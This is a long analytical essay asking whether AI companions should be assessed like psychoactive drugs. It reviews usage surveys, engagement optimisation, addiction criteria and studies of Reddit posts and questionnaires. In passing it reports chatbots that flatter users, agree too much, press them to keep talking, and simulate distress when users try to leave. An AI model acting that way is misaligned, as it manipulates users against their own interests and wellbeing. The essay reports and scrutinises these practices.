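# Should AI companions be assessed like psychoactive drugs?

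## What AI companions are and what drug frameworks do

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI and Nomi. A Replika user shapes a single persona and may talk to it for years, while Character.AI offers a large stock of characters, many written by other users. Some people form an attachment to these systems, an emotional bond that makes them seek closeness and feel distress at separation. Attachment is not a disorder, but some users have come to serious harm after long conversations. Lawyers, clinicians and legislators disagree about how to judge these products. One proposal is to borrow from how societies assess psychoactive drugs, which alter mood, thought or perception.

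Most companion use happens on products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which their makers present as general assistants. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites a British survey of 13-to-17-year-olds in which ChatGPT was the preferred "companion", at 78%. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that about a third of its respondents had used AI for emotional support within a year, while only 5% had used a chatbot marketed for companionship. The term "AI companion" therefore has to be defined by use rather than marketing. ChatGPT is a companion for someone who talks to it every night about a divorce, but not for a colleague who uses it for help with spreadsheets.

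### How many people use them

About half of American adults use no chatbot at all. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% ever use one and about a quarter do so daily. Companion use is much rarer. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives the breakdown from the same survey: 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five turns to them for emotional support. (JCOTS gives a combined figure of 14%, apparently by adding the 10 and the 4, which would count twice anyone who gave both answers.)

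Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey from May 2026, gives a far larger figure, classing 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This group includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves. Only 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of online adults. The 5% is close to Pew's 4%, so the two polls agree much better than their headline figures do. Of the broader group, 31%, or about 8% of online adults, consider their chatbot a friend.

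Percentages in other surveys also depend on who was counted. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users of language models, rather than of the British public as a whole, go to them for personal and emotional support. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, a notice of a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, reports that 15% of those who are dating, engaged or married regularly use romantic chatbots. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 2% for online adults unless romantic use is heavily concentrated among the young.

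Surveys disagree about how many teenagers use AI companions. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, about three in ten of them daily users among all teenagers surveyed, while 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. *Social AI Companions*, from the American child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion and 52% use one regularly, based on a survey earlier in 2025. The 72% and 64% figures conflict because companion users cannot outnumber users of all chatbots.

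The wording of the question probably explains most of the gap. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. A teenager who had only asked ChatGPT about algebra could easily have answered yes. The group's own researcher, Michael Robb, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have made this mistake, though he thought the true number was still large. The 72% is therefore a poor measure of companion use.

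Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), took the better approach of asking about behaviour instead of product type. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot. Of those who used AI in any form, 37% had at some time discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children. Outside the United States the share may be similar or higher. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain showed the least interest in AI overall. Those who used AI as a friend were also lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell which led to the other.

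A cautious estimate for the United States is that about one adult in twenty uses AI for company and one in ten for emotional support, and that somewhere between an eighth and a third of minors have confided in it, depending on their ages and the question asked. Even these figures are imprecise, because most of the surveys ask whether a person has ever done something, so someone who turned to AI on one bad evening is counted the same as someone in a two-year romance with it.

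### How a company optimises for engagement

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to increase how often, how long or how intensely people use it. Companies usually measure this by retention, the share of a given day's new users who return a day, a week or a month later. Other measures include session length and messages per user. Engineers give two versions of the app to two random groups of users and keep the version with the better results. This process can cause harm without anyone intending it, because retention can rise when conversations become more worthwhile or when they become harder to leave, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

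Designers can adjust several features of a companion. One is memory. If a companion recalls the name of a user's sister and the course of her illness, the user has a reason to stay, because a rival product would have to start from nothing. Another is persona, and general chatbots have moved in this direction too. JCOTS describes developers across the industry training models to have an appealing character, and quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, imagining a companion that would be "encouraging you, supporting you, teaching you". Notifications, which can arrive in the character's own voice, reach people who had not thought of opening the app. Some products add daily streaks or points.

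The model's training matters as much as the app around it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well on that prediction. This optimises for approval, although JCOTS describes it as optimising for engagement, and the effect depends on whose approval is used. Paid raters who check facts will push a model towards accuracy, while users who press a thumbs-up button will often push it towards flattery, because people like to hear that they are right. If the company trains on whether the user sent another message, it is optimising for engagement directly.

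AI companion companies have financial reasons to keep people using their products. Subscriptions renew monthly, so each further month that a user stays brings another payment. Advertising revenue grows with the time users spend, and a user who cares about a character may pay to unlock more of it. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) makes the strong claim that AI companies need to keep people on their products for as long as possible. This is roughly right for products that depend on advertising, but less clear for those with a flat monthly fee, because the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. A subscriber who talks until dawn may be less profitable than one who checks in twice a day and never cancels. A flat-fee company does best when users keep coming back, and pursuing that may be more troubling than pursuing long hours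 of use.

Users notice some of this. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of the companion group said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 35% said it agrees with them too much. These impressions cannot establish what any company trained its model to do. Frequent use is also poor evidence of enjoyment. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 47% of American teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot", the widest gap for any screen medium in the survey. This may be because teenagers treat AI as a tool, like a search engine. The survey did not separate companions from other chatbots, so it cannot show whether that explanation holds for companions.

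### Ranking, scheduling and diagnosis

"Treat it like a drug" could mean at least three things, because societies judge drugs with three separate tools.

Experts rank drugs by how much harm they do. A panel scores each drug on criteria such as deaths, dependence and injury to other people, weights each criterion, and adds up the results. When the panel scores harm to a whole population, the ranking applies to a particular country and time, because a drug that few people take does little harm overall, even if it is very dangerous to them.

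Scheduling determines who may legally make, prescribe, sell or hold a drug. The US government places each controlled drug in one of five legal categories, called schedules, based on its abuse potential (the likelihood that people will take it non-medically for its psychological effects), the dependence it can cause, and whether it has an accepted medical use. Medical use can decide which schedule a drug goes in. Heroin is a close chemical relative of morphine, and the body converts it into morphine, yet heroin is in Schedule I, which doctors cannot prescribe, while morphine is in Schedule II, which they can.

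In diagnosis, a clinician assesses whether an individual patient has lost control over their use of a drug and whether that use has harmed their work, health or relationships. The diagnosis does not depend on the drug's legal status or its place in any ranking.

Expert panels have ranked alcohol at or near the top of their lists of harmful drugs, yet American law explicitly exempts it from the drug schedules and controls it through licences, taxes and age limits. Most people who drink never meet the criteria for a disorder, and many come to no noticeable harm, while others become severely addicted and some die. These facts are compatible because a drug's overall harm, its legal status and its effect on a particular person are separate questions. The addiction of some drinkers therefore doesn't by itself show that alcohol should be banned, nor does the absence of problems in others show that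 it is harmless.

The same mistake is easy to make with companions, and the three tools require different facts about them. A panel ranking companions by the harm they do to a population would need to know how many people use them, and its totals would differ greatly depending on whether it started from 4% of adults or 27%. A clinician doesn't need that figure, and it need not matter to them whether a patient's companion runs on Replika or ChatGPT. A legislator has to define what a law covers, which is difficult when companions are defined by how people use them. JCOTS concludes that distinguishing companion products from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, since the risks come from shared technology and design. Its own evidence does not entirely support that conclusion. In one study it cites, general chatbots responded appropriately to adolescent mental-health emergencies more than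 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. A law confined to companion products would miss most companion use, but it might still cover some of the worst products.

The dispute over the drug comparison is partly about evidence and partly about which of these questions matters. Some public-health lawyers want companions treated like drugs and medical devices. In the Brookings commentary, the law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that a product that harms health should face health regulation. She notes that a new drug takes about nine years to reach the American market and a medical device about seven, while a chatbot can reach a hundred million people in two months. Some policy analysts see a moral panic that treats a few terrible cases as typical when millions are uneventful, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has objected to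 controls of this sort. The research does not clearly support either side. JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but it recommended legislation because the known cases were grave and companies had not shown that they would confirm safety voluntarily. Some clinicians take the risk seriously but think a diagnosis of companion addiction would be premature. In an American Psychological Association survey that JCOTS cites, 35% of psychologists reported having patients who had used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. Clinicians have no agreed test for when heavy use of a companion has become an illness.

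## When a repeated behaviour counts as an addiction

Gambling and video games are the only behavioural addictions (addictions to an activity rather than a drug) for which psychiatrists have official criteria. American clinicians mostly use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes and which is now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). Many other countries use the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*, eleventh revision (ICD-11). According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), the DSM recognises only gambling disorder, while the ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder. Neither manual has a diagnosis for chatbot use, so calling someone addicted to a companion relies on an analogy with these conditions.

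### The criteria for gambling and gaming

Under DSM-5, gambling disorder is persistent gambling that causes clinically significant impairment or distress and brings at least four of nine symptoms within 12 months. *Health-Related, Social and Cognitive Factors Explaining Gambling Addiction* lists the nine. The person:

1. needs to gamble with more and more money to get the same excitement;
2. becomes restless or irritable when trying to cut down or stop;
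3. has repeatedly tried and failed to control, reduce or stop gambling;
4. often has gambling on their mind;
5. often gambles when feeling distressed;
6. returns another day to win back losses;
7. lies to hide how much they gamble;
8. has put at risk or lost an important relationship, job, or educational or career opportunity because of gambling;
9. relies on other people for money to relieve a desperate financial situation.

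Clinicians do not diagnose gambling disorder if a manic episode better explains the gambling. The 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, made the criteria easier to meet. *Psychiatric morbidity and gambling disorder* (2025) reports that the association lowered the threshold from five symptoms to four and dropped an item on illegal acts.

Any four symptoms meet the threshold for gambling disorder, so two people can both have it without sharing any symptoms. One gambler might chase losses, lie, borrow money and have lost a job. Another might think about betting all day, bet when feeling low, need larger stakes and get irritable when cutting down. None of the second gambler's symptoms involves damage to anyone's life, which is why the separate requirement of impairment or distress is so important.

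DSM-5 also describes internet gaming disorder, but in Section III, which covers conditions that need more research. According to *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* (2025), a tentative diagnosis requires meeting five of nine criteria within 12 months. The criteria are preoccupation with games, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, failed attempts to cut down, loss of interest in other hobbies, continued gaming despite known problems, deceiving others about gaming, gaming to escape a bad mood, and risking or losing a relationship, job or education. Most of them are criteria for gambling disorder with the word "gambling" changed.

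The ICD-11 requires all three of these features for a diagnosis of gaming disorder: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming over other activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. According to *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11*, the pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in areas such as work, family and social life, normally over at least 12 months, though a clinician can diagnose sooner if the symptoms are severe. Tolerance, withdrawal and the number of hours played are not among the three features.

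### Why gambling moved beside drugs

The DSM first listed "pathological gambling" in 1980 and grouped it with disorders of impulse control until 2013. *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* describes a literature review for the 1994 edition that found little about the criteria beyond clinicians' opinions and anecdotes.

In 2013 the association moved gambling into the chapter on substance disorders. It said that gambling behaviours "activate reward systems similar to those activated by drugs of abuse" and that some symptoms look comparable. Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues add in *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions* that researchers had found shared risk factors, shared cognitive impairments and treatments that worked in similar ways. The association did not add the other behaviours it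 considered. *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* reports that the working groups found a large literature on internet gaming but wanted more, thought the research on shopping was even more preliminary, and judged the evidence on sex and eating insufficient.

The reward-system evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same systems respond to many ordinary pleasures. *Addicted to love*, by Earp, Wudarczyk and colleagues, cites research in which sweet food produced a reward signal as strong as a typical dose of cocaine, and brain scans in which pictures of a romantic partner strongly activated reward regions. Activating those regions is therefore not enough to classify a behaviour as an addiction. The case for gambling was stronger because it combined several kinds of evidence, including evidence from treatment. When the World Health Organization recognised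 gaming disorder, it likewise had reports from treatment providers that more gamers were seeking help.

### The six components

Researchers who study a possible new behavioural addiction usually start from a model by Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University. *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'* (2019) restates the six components he set out in 2005.

Salience means that the activity has become the most important thing in a person's life and dominates their thoughts, feelings and behaviour, even when they are doing something else. Mood modification is the "buzz" or numbing escape that the activity reliably brings. Tolerance is the need for more and more of the activity to get the same effect, as when a gambler has to raise the stakes to feel the same thrill. Withdrawal is the unpleasant state that follows stopping or cutting down. Conflict covers quarrels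 with other people, damage to work or other interests, and the person's own struggle over the activity. Relapse is the return to old patterns after a period of control.

Griffiths's rule of thumb is that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it". He holds that all six components must be present, so a person who feels no ill effects on stopping, or whose activity conflicts with nothing else in their life, is not addicted.

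### The case against copying drug criteria

Joël Billieux, Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues have argued for a decade that the usual research procedure makes it too easy to classify a behaviour as an addiction. As Flayelle and colleagues, including Billieux, describe it, researchers notice that some people do an activity a lot and assume that they are addicted. They then take the criteria for drug disorders, replace the drug with the activity, and turn the result into a questionnaire. If a survey shows that high scorers have traits associated with drug problems, such as depression, the researchers conclude that the addiction is real. No step could easily show that the activity is not an addiction, since unhappy people may do many things a lot.

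Published research supports this worry, with papers on addiction to dancing, studying, taking selfies, tanning, watching YouTube and being in love. One team set out to validate a scale for addiction to *mukbang*, videos of people eating enormous meals, in a sample where 43.2% did not watch every day and another 41.9% watched for less than an hour a day.

Some drug criteria also change meaning when researchers apply them to behaviour. Tolerance to heroin is a change in the body. For internet use, one author redefined tolerance as a need for better computer equipment, more software or more hours, but a person who buys a faster computer may simply like computers. An international panel of experts that rated the proposed criteria for gaming disorder agreed that loss of control, continued gaming despite harm, and interference with the rest of life were good signs of a disorder. The panel gave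 low ratings to tolerance, deception and gaming to escape a bad mood. A questionnaire that counts all these criteria equally will classify many enthusiasts as having a disorder.

The critics' other objection is that heavy use is often a way of coping with something else. Flayelle and colleagues describe a young woman who seemed addicted to her mobile phone because she could not control her use and it was damaging her work and relationships. She turned out to be phoning her boyfriend repeatedly for reassurance, because she was insecurely attached and could not calm herself in any other way. Treatment aimed at the phone would have missed this problem. An AI companion can supply endless reassurance, so a clinician who treated only the chatting might make the same mistake.

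To keep such cases out, *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* (Kardefelt-Winther et al., 2017) proposes a definition based on lasting impairment or distress, with four exclusions. A behaviour is not an addiction if an underlying disorder such as depression explains it better, if the harm results from a wilful choice (as with injuries in high-level sport), if the person is intensely involved but not significantly harmed, or if the behaviour is a coping strategy.

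### What the defenders answered

In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017), Griffiths replied by applying the exclusions to drugs. Many alcoholics drink to cope, many are depressed, and nearly everyone who takes a drug first does so wilfully, so few of them would count as addicts under the proposed rules. This is a strong objection, and in *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (2017), Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues responded by narrowing their coping exclusion to "a temporary coping strategy as an expected response to common stressors or losses". Someone whose coping goes on for years and wrecks their life can now qualify. They kept the exclusion for wilful choice, arguing that a person who has lost control is no longer choosing.

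Griffiths also agrees with the critics that published rates of behavioural addiction are probably too high, but he blames the questionnaires rather than the components model. The model requires all six components, while most scales built on it set a lower cut-off, and many of their questions leave out the harm in the original definitions. He adds that dropping tolerance and withdrawal could inflate the rates further, because a shorter list is easier to satisfy. That holds when every item is compulsory, but not for scales that only require a certain score, because an item that doesn't indicate harm can put an enthusiast over the cut-off.

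Some behaviours do meet the critics' definition. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* uses it to separate ordinary daydreaming from a form that impairs daily functioning and social relations. Both camps want evidence of harm, and they disagree mostly about method. Griffiths thinks shared symptoms are what make something an addiction, while Billieux and colleagues would begin with interviews about the behaviour itself and only then write a questionnaire.

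In *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, Brand, Rumpf and colleagues proposed three tests for treating a new behaviour as an addictive disorder under the ICD-11. First, multiple scientific studies must show that people suffer negative consequences and functional impairment because of the behaviour. Second, theories of addiction must describe and explain it better than other theories do. Third, data from interviews, surveys, experiments and, where possible, biology must suggest that it involves the same mechanisms as other addictions. They found varying degrees of support on these tests for problematic pornography use, shopping and social networking.

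For companions, the requirement about theory may be the hardest to meet, because addiction is not the only serious explanation for heavy use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains it through attachment theory, which began as the study of bonds between infants and their carers. The paper argues that companions attract unusually strong attachment because they are always available, seem to empathise and never judge. Some apps also simulate distress when a user tries to leave, which engages the user's urge to care for others as well as their need for comfort. Attachment theory can therefore explain why people find it hard to stop using companions, and it does not treat the bond itself as an illness.

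### Hobbyists, patients and mourners

A keen amateur chess player might think about openings at work, play to cheer herself up, play more each year, feel restless on holiday without a board, and have twice broken a promise to cut down. On a loosely worded questionnaire, she would have five of Griffiths's six components of addiction. She lacks the sixth, conflict, so she would not count as addicted under either Griffiths's model or the ICD-11. If she starts losing sleep and missing deadlines, it is less clear whether she is addicted, because people may reasonably sacrifice some things for a passion. A clinician would then have to find out whether she could stop if she decided to. Impaired control therefore matters as much as harm, and hours of play are a poor measure of either.

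A patient can depend on a drug without being addicted to it. Someone who takes an opioid painkiller exactly as prescribed may need a higher dose after some months to get the same relief, and will feel ill if he stops suddenly, yet the drug may be the reason he can work. Tolerance and withdrawal are two of the 11 DSM-5 criteria for a substance use disorder, and meeting two is enough for a diagnosis. However, the manual does not count them when a patient takes a medicine as prescribed under medical supervision.

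Research on AI often blurs this distinction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some treated "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, while others separated them by severity. A person who would struggle without a nightly talk with an AI companion is dependent on it in the ordinary sense, but that dependence may or may not be bad for them.

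Grief is harder to classify. A widower may think about his wife constantly, long for her company and neglect his friends, and nobody would call him an addict. Suppose he now spends every evening talking to an AI companion. Under the revised exclusion from Billieux and colleagues, this is temporary coping with a common loss, not a disorder. If he is still doing it in five years and has let everything else go, the exclusion no longer applies, but no one has specified when in between it stops applying. The ICD-11's 12 months could serve as a rough marker, though many people grieve for longer.

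Some addiction researchers hope that craving will better distinguish addiction from other repeated behaviour. Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues (2026), in *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, distinguish normal craving, such as the desire for company during isolation, from the craving found in addiction, which is unwanted, outlasts the deprivation and crowds out other rewards. They propose that this second kind may be central to all addictions, but accept that more data are needed. The test is hard to apply to the widower because his deprivation does not end, so nobody can observe whether his craving would outlast it. The same problem arises with a lonely person who longs for an AI companion. A researcher would have to see whether the longing persists once that person has human company.

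### Can the criteria tell love from addiction?

New love is the most awkward case because it matches the list of addiction symptoms so well. Fisher, Xu and colleagues (2016) report in *Intense, Passionate, Romantic Love* that people newly in love show euphoria, craving, tolerance, dependence, withdrawal and relapse. They call romantic love a natural and often positive addiction that evolved to encourage couples to bond.

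Social attachment and drug addiction are also biologically similar. *The behavioral, anatomical and pharmacological parallels between social attachment, love and addiction* (Burkett and Young, 2012) compares research on drug addiction with research on the bonds between parents and offspring and between mates. Burkett and Young found strong overlap in where and how dopamine, opioids and a hormone involved in stress act in the brain. The main difference they propose is that two other chemicals, oxytocin and vasopressin, bring social information into attachment, a process with no counterpart in drug addiction. They conclude that social attachment "may be understood as a behavioral addiction" to another individual.

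We should be cautious about using the overlap between addiction and attachment in the brain as evidence against AI companions. One proposed explanation for the overlap is that drugs of abuse may act on brain systems that evolved for attachment. If so, those systems will be active in anyone who is attached to anything, and a researcher who saw them active in a companion user's brain scan could not tell from it whether the user was addicted to the companion or merely fond of it.

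Earp and colleagues describe a narrow and a broad view of love as an addiction. On the narrow view, only extreme and harmful love is an addiction, and it is produced by abnormal processes in the brain. On the broad view, an addiction is just a strong appetite, and everyone who loves is at least weakly addicted. Estimates of how common love addiction is depend heavily on which view is used. *Addicted to love?*, a study of a Brazilian questionnaire, cites estimates from about 3% of people to nearly everyone. Earp and colleagues also consider possible differences between love and drug-taking. Sexual desire fades for a while after it is satisfied, nearly everybody hopes to fall in love, and much of the pain of love comes from rejection, which doesn't happen with drugs. They judge these to be differences of degree. The signals that limit natural appetites can fail, as the sense of fullness does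 in people with binge-eating disorder, and much of an addict's suffering likewise comes from being unable to get the drug.

"Addicted to Love" argues that we can decide whom to treat without settling when love counts as an addiction, because the decision should depend on how much the love harms the person's well-being. For example, a doctor can help someone leave a destructive relationship without first deciding whether it is an addiction.

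This is sensible, but the criteria separate addiction from ordinary attachment less well than they seem to. Attachment already includes seeking closeness and feeling distress at separation, so salience and withdrawal will turn up in any strong bond. Comfort from a loved one is mood modification. Couples also want more time together, which resembles tolerance, and they part and reunite, which resembles relapse. Of the six components, only conflict separates a damaging bond from an ordinary one, and even happy couples have some conflict. Tracking a relationship over time helps a little. Zou, Song and colleagues (2016) observe in *Romantic Love vs. Drug Addiction May Inspire a New Treatment for Addiction* that the addiction-like features of early love gradually disappear as the relationship progresses, so a researcher who followed people for a few years could learn more than one who surveyed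 them once. Impaired control helps more, because someone who keeps trying to leave and cannot is in a different position from someone who is glad to stay.

Judgements of harm also depend partly on what one thinks makes a life go well. Earp and colleagues note that if pleasure is what counts, a person could be better off in a rapturous love even if they lose a good deal elsewhere. On that view, someone who gives up dating because they prefer their AI companion might be thriving. A clinician who thinks that human relationships matter in themselves would disagree, and the disagreement can't be settled with a symptom checklist. Lost jobs, lost sleep and self-neglect are more clearly harmful.

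### The argument that companion use is an addiction

The case for companion addiction usually takes the following form, though its defenders seldom set it out in full:

1. Some users report that a companion dominates their thoughts, lifts their mood, takes up more and more of their time, leaves them distressed when they are without it, disrupts their lives and defeats their attempts to quit.
2. These reports show that the users have the six components.
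3. Anyone who has the six components towards an activity is addicted to it.
4. So some companion users are addicted.

The argument is valid, and few people would deny that such reports exist. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, illustrates each component with a quotation from a user. It is less certain that the reports are evidence of the components. The study relabels tolerance as "attachment to chatbot" and defines it by escalating use, whereas for Griffiths tolerance means needing more of an activity to get the *same* effect. A user who talks to a companion for longer each month may be getting more out of it, as people do in a new friendship.

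Billieux and his colleagues object mainly to the premise that the six components are enough for addiction. They hold that resemblance to drug symptoms proves little unless the behaviour also causes serious and lasting impairment. The strength of this objection depends on how one defines the components. If a high score on a typical questionnaire is enough to establish them, the critics are right, and the chess player and the happy lover are counterexamples. Griffiths's stricter definitions build real damage into conflict and salience, which makes the premise much more plausible but means that far more evidence is needed to show that any companion user has all six components. The argument looks stronger than it is when people use the loose definitions to find the components and the strict ones to infer addiction.

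Even a sound version of the argument would show only that some users are addicted, not that companion use in general is an addiction. Some people have gambling disorder, but that does not make everyone who buys a lottery ticket an addict.

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on drug criteria, and found no convincing evidence of the impaired control, distress and functional impairment that the label requires. In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances compares free chatbots to a drug pusher's free samples, yet calls it "far too early" to add chatbot diagnoses to the diagnostic manuals. Both pieces appeared while the research was growing quickly. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues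 reviewed, 21 were published in 2025.

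## Whether companion users show dependence

Most of the evidence that people become dependent on AI companions comes from Reddit, where users write under pseudonyms about habits they may hide from their families. Researchers have searched these posts for Griffiths's six components of addiction: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. They have found people in serious trouble, but they can't tell from the posts how common such people are.

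### What users describe on Reddit

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types of use. In escapist roleplay (125 entries), users lose themselves in stories they create with the chatbot, often with many characters. In the pseudosocial companion type (86 entries), they become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner. In the epistemic rabbit hole type (13 entries), they ask questions compulsively. The other entries had no clear type.

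More of these users were absorbed in a fictional world than attached to a companion. Maladaptive daydreaming came up in 22 entries, and at least one user had struggled with it long before trying a chatbot.

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. Of these, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. As a share of all 334 entries, 19% described conflict and 11% withdrawal. Some accounts are still alarming. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and wrote that doing anything else made their chest hurt.

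The team did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more time. They suggest that tolerance to chatbots may instead mean opening more conversations and using the chatbot for more purposes. That is possible, but people also use any product more often and for more purposes when they find it useful. Under Griffiths's model, an addiction must have all six components, so an account without tolerance does not describe one.

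In a study led from Drexel University, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) read 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who said they were 13 to 17. Some had skipped classes or meals, lost sleep, or given up drawing and writing. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. The most common complaint, in 60 posts (19%), was frustration at being unable to stop. Forty posts (13%) described putting Character.AI ahead of everything else, and 15 (5%) described quitting and going back. Only five described needing more time or deeper engagement to stay satisfied.

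The Drexel team counted shame as a form of conflict, and 18 posts expressed it. Shame is weak evidence of harm, because it may come from other people's opinions of AI companions. A teenager who hides a harmless hobby because classmates would mock it may feel ashamed too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a later study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, suggests that users feel stigma over what their use seems to reveal about their character.

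*Frictionless Love* covers far more material in much less depth. Its researchers, mostly at Nokia Bell Labs, gathered 248,830 posts from seven forums and used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between users and companions. The model gave the companion in each exchange a role, and the researchers grouped these into ten, including friend (36% of exchanges), romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%). They also used the model to look for signs of the six components. Mood modification was the most common. Disruption to daily life appeared most often with coaches, in 25% of exchanges, compared with 17% for friends. People who use a companion as a coach may simply write more about their jobs and goals, so this is weak evidence against romance being the main danger.

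The researchers also set a low bar for what counted as a "sign" of addiction. One user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work, which they present as an example of both mood modification and salience. A flirtatious message from a new human partner can cause the same reactions, so this standard would count ordinary romantic excitement as two signs of addiction.

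### What the posts can establish

The UBC and Drexel teams selected posts that reported signs of addiction, so their samples cannot show that addiction is common. The Drexel team searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "craving" and "unhealthy", while the UBC team discarded entries by people who discussed chatbot addiction without reporting it in themselves. The Character.AI forum alone has more than 2.5 million members, and most of them never wrote a post that either team would have collected. The samples could also understate the problem, since some of the worst-affected users may be too ashamed or too absorbed to post.

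Percentages within the samples are also unreliable as rates of symptoms. Nobody asked the Reddit posters about each symptom, so someone who complains about lost sleep may also have withdrawal symptoms that they didn't think to mention.

The posts are even weaker evidence about causes. One teenager in the Drexel study used Character.AI now and then until they began to sink into depression, then used it every day. The app may have deepened the depression, but by this account the depression began before the daily use. Coping was also the most common reason teenagers gave for starting, in 39 posts, while only eight mentioned entertainment.

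The reasons people stopped are more informative. In 18 of the Drexel posts, use fell after the teenager made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things, and some wrote that the urge faded. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a very small sample. All four companion users who tried to build human relationships said it helped, but the three roleplay users who tried it said it did not. Roleplay users did better with substitutes such as writing, drawing and gaming. If a craving for company disappears once someone has company, it looks more like ordinary loneliness than the persistent craving that some researchers consider central to addiction. But people who made friends and still could not stop may have had less reason to post about it.

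In the posts, some people report losing control of their use and suffering as a result. These reports are enough to justify clinical studies.

### How questionnaires produce high rates

To estimate how common dependence is, researchers use questionnaires. Most of these adapt addiction criteria to AI, a practice that Billieux and colleagues criticise. The developers then check that people's answers to the different statements correlate. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which has 11 statements and was tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The scores were consistent, stayed stable on retesting, and rose with depression and time spent using ChatGPT.

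None of this shows that a high scorer has a disorder. Consistency means that the statements measure the same thing, which could be enthusiasm rather than illness. To find out, clinicians would have to interview high and low scorers without knowing their scores, then check whether the high scorers' lives had suffered more. Research on problematic chatbot use still lacks clinical evidence of this kind, according to the review.

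Questionnaire statements adapted from drug criteria can inflate rates of addiction because they also describe ordinary use. On one scale, people report whether they feel "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when they cannot use AI chatbots. A student with an essay due in an hour could reasonably agree during an outage. On another, people report whether they become fully absorbed, as readers of a good novel also do. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises this problem for social media questionnaires, which also borrow drug criteria and add all the answers into a single score. Developers adapted some of the chatbot scales from those questionnaires.

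The cut-off can also inflate rates. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* classes anyone in the top quarter of scores as "high", so about a quarter of the original sample had to be "high", however well or unwell they were. The paper warns that a high score does not indicate clinical addiction, but the word "addiction" in the scale's name encourages readers to think it does.

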